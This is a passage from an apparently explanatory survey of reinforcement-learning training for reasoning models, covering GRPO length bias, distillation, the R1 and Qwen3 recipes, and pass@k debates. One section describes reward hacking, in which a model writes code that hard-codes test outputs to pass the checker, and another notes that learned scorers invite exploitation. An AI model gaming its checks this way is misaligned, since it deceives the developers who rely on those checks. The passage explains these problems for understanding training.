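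Each update used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. The full run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million responses and took 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| MATH, second-hardest of five levels | About 78% | About 95% |
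| MATH, hardest level | About 55% | About 90% |
| Frequency of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" | – | 5 to 7 times the starting level |

Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final AIME score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for people who take the exam. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the same AIME results.

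R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer during training, eventually using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem and check the work. In one trace that DeepSeek highlights, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

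Guo and colleagues overstate the case when they attribute the longer traces "solely" to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The late rise of "wait" began at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to that too. Liu and colleagues also found that V3's base model wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, which matters for the later question of whether training adds new ability.

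R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model followed formatting instructions poorly. DeepSeek trained R1 with additional stages to fix these problems.

### Biases in length and difficulty

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning traces can grow during training partly because of the GRPO formula, which divides each response's total by its length, $|o_i|$. Researchers had at first taken such growth in R1-Zero as a sign that it was learning to reason more thoroughly. If two wrong responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −0.58, the division leaves a push of −0.0058 on each token of the short response but only −0.00058 on each token of the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and it favours short correct responses over long ones. Many people had used this division without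 noticing that it was a choice. All five of the open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues examined included it, although PPO's own formula does not.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response length. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion weights. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Responses still got longer as the reward rose under Dr. GRPO, so the bias accounts for only some of the growth. It is uncertain how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the objective in DeepSeek's R1 paper is written for whole responses and does not show a division by length.

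*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler procedure based on supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. This fits the explanation that long traces come partly from how training penalises failure.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each problem counts. Without the division, the multiplier on the update is the square of the standard deviation. This is 0.11 for a problem with one correct response out of eight and 0.25 for an evenly split problem, so the hard problem counts for less than half as much. With the division, the multipliers are 0.33 and 0.50, and the hard problem counts for two-thirds as much. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems than it would if it maximised average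 accuracy.

Liu and colleagues treat this as an error to correct, while Bay and Yearick see it as a choice about what to optimise. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, with 6,000 problems and groups of eight, 17.0% of GRPO's total update came from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. The average success rate on the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start rose to 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation used a separate adjustable number for each problem instead of a language model, so learning to solve one problem could not help with another. Dr. GRPO also takes smaller steps at the same learning rate, which may explain some of its slower progress.

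### Scoring the answer or each step

A final answer is a crude basis for a reward because a response can contain nine good steps and one slip, or reach the right answer through two errors that cancel. Process supervision, which scores each step, was a promising alternative before reasoning models appeared. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems. They trained one model on these labels to score steps, and another on final answers to score whole solutions. Each model picked the best of 1,860 sampled solutions to each test problem. The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, the answer-based scorer for 72%, and a majority vote for 70%.

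That experiment used the scores to choose among finished solutions. Using them as rewards is harder, because training then searches for whatever the scorer overrates. DeepSeek tried step scoring and gave it up for three reasons:

- General reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step.
- Judging whether a step is correct is difficult. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
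- A learned scorer invites exploitation, and retraining it to keep up costs more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek agrees that step scorers are good at ranking finished responses, but did not find their benefit in training worth the extra computation. It also abandoned an attempt to search through partial solutions the way game-playing programs search through moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search relied on a model to rate unfinished solutions, which was hard to train.

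*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring the final answer as now the predominant approach for leading reasoning models. This approach scales well because one stored answer or set of tests can be used to score any number of responses, whatever method they use. It also puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning trace. OpenAI wants to avoid such pressure so that it can monitor what its models write.

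When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess earns full reward. DeepSeek's training questions for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a proof has no final answer to compare. Proofs written in a formal language avoid this problem because software can check every line, and Lambert lists a project that trained on such checks before o1.

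### Shortcuts past the checker

A checker measures only what its designers thought to test. In Lambert's Fibonacci example, a program could return 55 when the input is 10 and otherwise return the input unchanged. It would pass all three tests and earn a reward of 1, although it gives the wrong result for most other inputs. If the model writes such a program during training, GRPO reinforces it as it would a correct one.

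Better tests reduce the problem. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that exposed errors in known faulty solutions. These tests catch the kinds of mistakes people had already made, but a model in training may make new kinds.

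Checkers can also be too strict. A program that compares text exactly will reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", and training will then push the model away from a correct solution. Developers therefore ask the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and use software that recognises equivalent expressions.

Lambert considers training on mathematics and code fairly robust to exploitation, and DeepSeek judged its rule-based rewards robust too. But DeepSeek's experience comes mostly from problems with short answers or contest-style tests. It did little reinforcement learning on larger software-engineering tasks because checking each attempt took too long.

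### Training without a checker

Most requests to a language model, such as for an essay, a summary or advice, have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1 on such tasks mainly with supervised examples, plus a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning with reward models. Researchers have since looked for rewards that work without such a program but are harder to exploit than a reward model.

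A small extension is to have a language model compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek gave V3 a question, the reference answer and a response, and had it return "correct" or "incorrect". DeepSeek found this method fairly resistant to exploitation when the answer was a phrase or a sentence. It worked less well for long-form writing, where a good response may differ greatly from the reference.

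Wang and colleagues also do without a judge. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, needs only questions with reference answers, which can be ordinary text. The model writes several traces for a question but doesn't have to produce its own answer. The software places the reference answer after each trace and measures the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. A trace earns a reward if it makes the reference answer more probable than it would be with no trace. The rewards then go through the same group comparison as in GRPO.

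The result depends on how the method combines the token probabilities. Suppose a reference answer has four tokens, three easy ones with a probability of 0.9 each and a hard one with a probability of 0.1. Trace A raises the hard token's probability to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. Trace B raises each easy token's probability to 0.97 and leaves the hard one at 0.1.

| Way of combining | No trace | Trace A | Trace B |
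|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.753 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Sum, with each token weighted by 1 / its probability without a trace | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The ordinary average scores trace B slightly higher, although only trace A helps with the difficult part. Wang and colleagues argue that this average can reward empty or trivial traces, and training with it collapsed in their experiments. The other two ways of combining give trace A a clearly higher score.

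The researchers trained three base models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 200,000 question-answer pairs from the Tülu 3 collection. Their method did better than supervised fine-tuning on the same data and better than their own versions of three earlier methods that don't use checkers, with the largest gains on complex reasoning. The models are small, and the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against checked rewards where a checker exists. The reward also depends on the wording of one reference answer, so a trace that leads to a different but equally good essay may get no reward.

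Label-free methods train a model without reference answers. Wang and colleagues describe methods from 2025 that reward a model for being confident, or for giving the most common answer among its own samples. This can work when the model is usually right, because the most common answer is then a good substitute for the correct one. But it can also discourage exploration, make responses less varied and reinforce errors the model already makes. In the example with the primes below 20, three of the eight responses ended in 78 and only two in the correct answer, 77, so a majority vote would have rewarded the model for counting 1 as a prime.

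## Learning to reason from examples, and switching reasoning on and off

Once one model reasons well, developers can train other models on what it writes. This is distillation, and it takes three steps:

1. A strong model (the teacher) writes reasoning traces and answers for many problems, usually several per problem.
2. A program or another model checks the answers, and the developers drop the responses that got them wrong.
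3. A smaller model (the student) learns to predict the remaining responses token by token.

In the earlier example of adding up the primes below 20, the developers would keep the two responses that end in 77 and drop the other six. If $x$ is a question and $y$ is the teacher's trace and answer, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

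The student learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but is trained only on the teacher's tokens. Reinforcement learning with a checked answer gives one reward for a whole response, while a 5,000-token trace gives the student 5,000 tokens to predict, so the student learns more from each response. The dropped responses have no effect on the student, whereas reinforcement learning would make them less probable. Wolfe points out in *Demystifying Reasoning Models* that sampling responses and training on the best ones, known as rejection sampling, was already common for chat models such as Llama.

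### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek used this procedure as part of R1's training. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and it followed instructions poorly, so DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the stages and reports scores after each one. The scores include IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers its responses.

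| Stage | Purpose | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | – | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces | Readable, conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Stronger reasoning in one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Adding writing, factual questions and software work | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
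| 4. Reinforcement learning with checked and preference rewards | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

For the first stage, DeepSeek sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using these as a guide, and people checked the results. In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, so a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 received an extra 0.9 on an English question. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding results.

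In the third stage, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model instead of continuing with the second-stage model. It trained the base model on roughly 600,000 correct reasoning responses that the second-stage model had generated, so R1 is partly distilled from an earlier version of itself. Another 200,000 examples covered other tasks. For some of these, DeepSeek had V3 write a reasoning trace before answering, but simple messages such as "hello" got a direct reply.

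R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%), but R1 was far better at programming and following instructions. The extra training stages made the model more useful overall but did not improve every kind of reasoning.

### Small models trained on R1's traces

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

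| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but did much worse on science questions and code. Distillation had taught it how to work through mathematics problems without making it better in general.

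DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled version on all three. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, and it only applies when a better model already exists. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but concludes that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

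Ordinary distillation has a weakness: the student only practises continuing the teacher's text. When it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training may not have covered. Alibaba's Qwen team therefore added a second phase for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family, described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). In this phase, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The team compared this with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model that had already gone through ordinary distillation:

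| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

### A thousand examples

Two projects from early 2025 showed that a capable model can learn to reason from 1,000 or fewer examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve. They picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496, covering 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. *LIMO* (2025) used only 817 examples.

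| Model | Examples | AIME | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 |
| R1's distilled 32-billion-weight Qwen | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

Making s1 continue reasoning when it would have stopped raised its AIME score from 50% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so that is a gain of two.

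Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought little improvement. The examples did not all need correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong ones, and their automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the 1,000. The teacher model probably matters too. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Sky-T1's came from an early Qwen reasoning model and Bespoke-32B's from R1.

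A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the student model must already know most of what it needs. *LIMO* proposes two conditions for this training to work: enough relevant knowledge from pretraining, and well-constructed traces that show how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the s1 work, goes further and concludes that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". That is plausible, but models may have already practised some of this reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek notes that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions.

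Small training sets seem to have limits. R1's training offers a fairly clean comparison, because its first and third stages both fine-tuned V3's base model. The model scored 59.0% on AIME after training on thousands of examples in the first stage, and 78.1% after training on 800,000 in the third. The larger set produced the higher score even though the model that wrote most of it scored 74.0% on AIME, below the 77.9% of R1-Zero, the source of the smaller set. DeepSeek attributes the low first-stage score to the small size of the set. A weak starting model is an even bigger obstacle. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen scored 28.9% after training on all 800,000 examples, far below s1, which trained on 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match the larger set.

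### One model with two modes

A model trained only on long traces will tend to write one for every request. Qwen3 is a well-documented case of a model that learned to answer directly as well. Its two flagship models went through four stages:

1. **First examples.** An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote traces for problems that a chat model could not solve without written steps. The team removed wrong answers, repetition and obvious guesses, and kept this stage short to leave room for later improvement.
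2. **Reinforcement learning.** Training on just 3,995 checkable problems raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.
3. **Mixing the modes.** The team fine-tuned the model on examples with and without reasoning. The model's own correct responses supplied the reasoning examples, which helped preserve what it had learned.
4. **General reinforcement learning.** Rewards covered more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the switch between modes.

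In the third stage, a short flag in the user's message or the system message indicated whether the model should reason. Examples with reasoning had a trace between opening and closing markers, and examples without it kept the markers but had nothing between them. Some reasoning examples had no flag, so that the model would reason by default. In long conversations the team inserted several flags at random, and the model had to follow the most recent one.

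Because the model has learned to answer directly after an empty trace, software can switch reasoning off by writing one itself. On a test of whether models follow the flags, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the six smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes through distillation rather than the mixing stage.

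Combining the modes had a small cost on hard problems:

| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Spotting questions with false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. With reasoning off, the final model scored only 31.0% on AIME.

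LG trained EXAONE-4.0 in a different order. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of published methods, LG trained the model on direct answers and reasoning together, then used preference training to favour correct, brief responses in a consistent language.

An empty trace can also work as an improvised off switch. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) replaced the trace with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." When tokens were limited, this gave better results than letting the model reason and cutting it off. But newer models may need a more specific signal. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a November test of 21 open models that accept images, video or other media, found that 13 had an official reasoning mode. Qwen3.8-27B sets the effort level with an extra line in the prompt, and Gemma 4 uses a flag. When the testers left these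 instructions in place but supplied an empty trace, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than with reasoning officially off. The prompt presumably still called for reasoning that the trace lacked, a combination that may have been rare in training.

### Length penalties and effort levels

The simplest way to limit a model's reasoning without turning it off is to cut the trace short. Qwen3's software can stop the trace at a chosen number of tokens and insert an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far. The Qwen team never directly trained the model to answer from partial reasoning. This ability appeared once the model had learned to answer both with and without reasoning, and accuracy rose smoothly with the number of tokens allowed.

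Developers can also train a model to write less by subtracting a little reward for each token. Suppose four responses to a problem are all correct and have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Without a penalty, they get equal rewards, so they provide no training signal for GRPO. With the penalty, their advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and training favours the shorter responses. These values are the same however small the penalty is, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every response is wrong, the same penalty favours the shortest one, which could teach the model to give up early on hard problems. Applying the penalty only to correct responses avoids this.

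Unlike a length penalty, which makes a model briefer in general, an effort level has to change the length of a response on request. K2-V2 learned its three effort levels from examples alone. Reinforcement learning can also help because, as Wolfe notes, a simple rule can check whether a response has the requested length. *BudgetThinker* (2025) combined the two methods, first fine-tuning a model to understand control tokens for a length budget and then using reinforcement learning, which raised the model's accuracy at every budget tested.

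A reasoning model has to learn when to stop. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes kept reasoning until they ran out of space and never answered, so the testers had to cap the traces at 32,000 tokens. The report suggests that the smallest models may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own responses, since larger models in the same families stop more reliably. This fits Qwen3-4B's training, which relied on distillation, but the models' small size could also be the cause.

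### What the student copies besides skill

A student model learns to predict all of the teacher's text, including its style. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often because DeepSeek chose first-person examples that it thought users would find more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says the vivid reasoning comes mainly from DeepSeek's design. A distilled model that writes "wait, let me check" may likewise be repeating its teacher's phrase, whether or not a useful check follows.

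A model can also learn errors from its training examples. Filtering by the final answer removes many bad traces but keeps those that reach the right answer by faulty steps. DeepSeek argues that examples written by people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model would benefit from seeing.

DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by those models. To rule out copying from o1, DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1-preview. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its chat version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without copied o1 traces, though they could still have helped later models.

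### What laboratories have not published

R1 and Qwen3 are well documented by the standards of the field. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for publication in *Nature*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls this rare for an AI company. OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. Wolfe notes that OpenAI's account of how the model improved consisted of a short statement and a plot.

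Outsiders therefore don't know how many examples the leading laboratories use before reinforcement learning, how much their smaller models learn from larger ones, or exactly how they train effort levels. It is reasonable to guess that the laboratories combine the same basic methods, but outsiders can't infer the proportions from R1 and Qwen3. Even the open recipes have gaps. Qwen3's first traces came from QwQ-32B, and Muennighoff and colleagues list the training method of that model's preview version as undisclosed.

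## Whether training adds new ability

Reinforcement learning on checked answers makes models solve far more problems on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about what it changes. Some think the trained model only finds more reliably the solutions its base model could already find with enough attempts. Others think it also learns to solve problems the base model could not. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) calls these the "sharpening" and "creation" views. If training only sharpens, progress should stall once a model reliably solves everything its base model could solve occasionally. Further progress would then require better pretraining or a stronger teacher.

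A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle a base model could write any solution. A useful test of what it can do therefore limits it to a practical number of attempts.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so testers usually sample a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

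$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. For $k=1$, the estimate is $1-8/10$, or 20%. For $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so the estimate is $1-56/252$, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

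A model can improve at small $k$ and get worse at large $k$. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

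### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 answers per problem, the trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at $k=128$. Results on code and on mathematics with images were similar, though those comparisons started from models that had already had further training.

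They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

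The losses at large $k$ are less consistent than the gains at $k=1$. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, the models trained with them all scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at $k=256$ (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference in either direction.

A problem provides no learning signal in GRPO when every response in the group is wrong, which helps explain why training might not expand the range of problems a model can solve. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses will contain a success only 0.8% of the time. Updates from easier problems keep changing the model, and may make the rare solution even less likely. Distillation doesn't require the student to find a solution first. In the same study, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base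 model at every $k$.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case where developers used this question to decide how to spend money. At $k=64$, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the developers cancelled a planned longer run. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, and they call the result decisive only for their own setup.

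### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model that gets 1,024 attempts at a problem can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model doesn't guess at random, but it may reach plausible numbers through faulty steps.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a response only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had sound reasoning, the score at $k=5$ would fall from 78% to 50%.

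They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was checked, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to $k=1{,}024$. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data was collected. On MATH-500 and another competition set, the base model needed only a few attempts, which left less room for a difference to show. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

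The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-weight reasoning model that checked each response several times. Wen and colleagues verified some of its decisions by hand, but they list the judge as a limitation. They also required reasoning to be complete, so the judge could reject a base model's sound but terse solution. Yue and colleagues had also checked by hand some solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one, but these samples are too small to settle much.

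Coding problems are a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test case by luck. The evidence from code conflicts, however. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models on code, while Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead over the base model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

### Training for longer, or from a different starting point

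*ProRL* (2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon and often trained on mathematics alone. Its recipe uses many more training steps, varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference copy in the KL penalty. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), *ProRL* claims that this training made some problems solvable that the base model missed even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues add that *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss on pass@k. So a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others, and a benchmark average hides this. The developers in *What Broke & Why* had not tried this recipe and leave open whether it would have worked.

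Whether reinforcement learning adds ability may depend as much on the model it starts from as on how long it runs. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 1-billion-weight model saved at different points in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on early copies failed. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose when reinforcement learning came directly after pretraining. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, a drop the researchers attribute to the fine-tuning.

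That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts ($k=32$), and the base models in the earlier study often needed more than that to catch up.

Another way past the limit is to give the model some solutions from a stronger source. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model barely solved or just failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of them, and the model trained on these before reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is good evidence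 that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone because a teacher supplied some of the solutions.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do beforehand, and distinguishes three situations:

- **The model sometimes produces full solutions.** Training makes them more frequent, which is sharpening.
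- **It has the necessary skills but rarely combines them.** Training can teach new combinations if the model occasionally succeeds.
- **It lacks some of the skills.** Reinforcement learning has little to reward, and the model first needs other training.

The two views differ in the second situation. Suppose a model can double a number and can add three, but has never done both in sequence. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, withheld the combinations, and found that reinforcement learning could teach combinations that carried over to new settings. In Qu's own tests on three small models, a model that knew every part still did not improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. Providing a modest number of worked combinations made reinforcement learning effective.

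### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out existing ability, it might work even with a poor reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this to an extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards:

| What earned a reward | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
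| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The coin flip contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

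Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code while solving problems, although it could not run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses. It answered correctly in 61% of the responses with code and 28% of those without. After training with any reward except the one for correct answers, it wrote code in around 90% or more of its responses. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered a Llama chat model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

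Random rewards push each response up as often as down on average, so they should not favour code by themselves. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code to GRPO's clip, which limits changes in proportion to a token's probability. In the earlier example, a token at 0.50 could gain 0.10, but a token at 0.01 could gain only 0.002. The clip therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When they removed it, the steady gain disappeared, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

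Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clip's bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They attribute the gains instead to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

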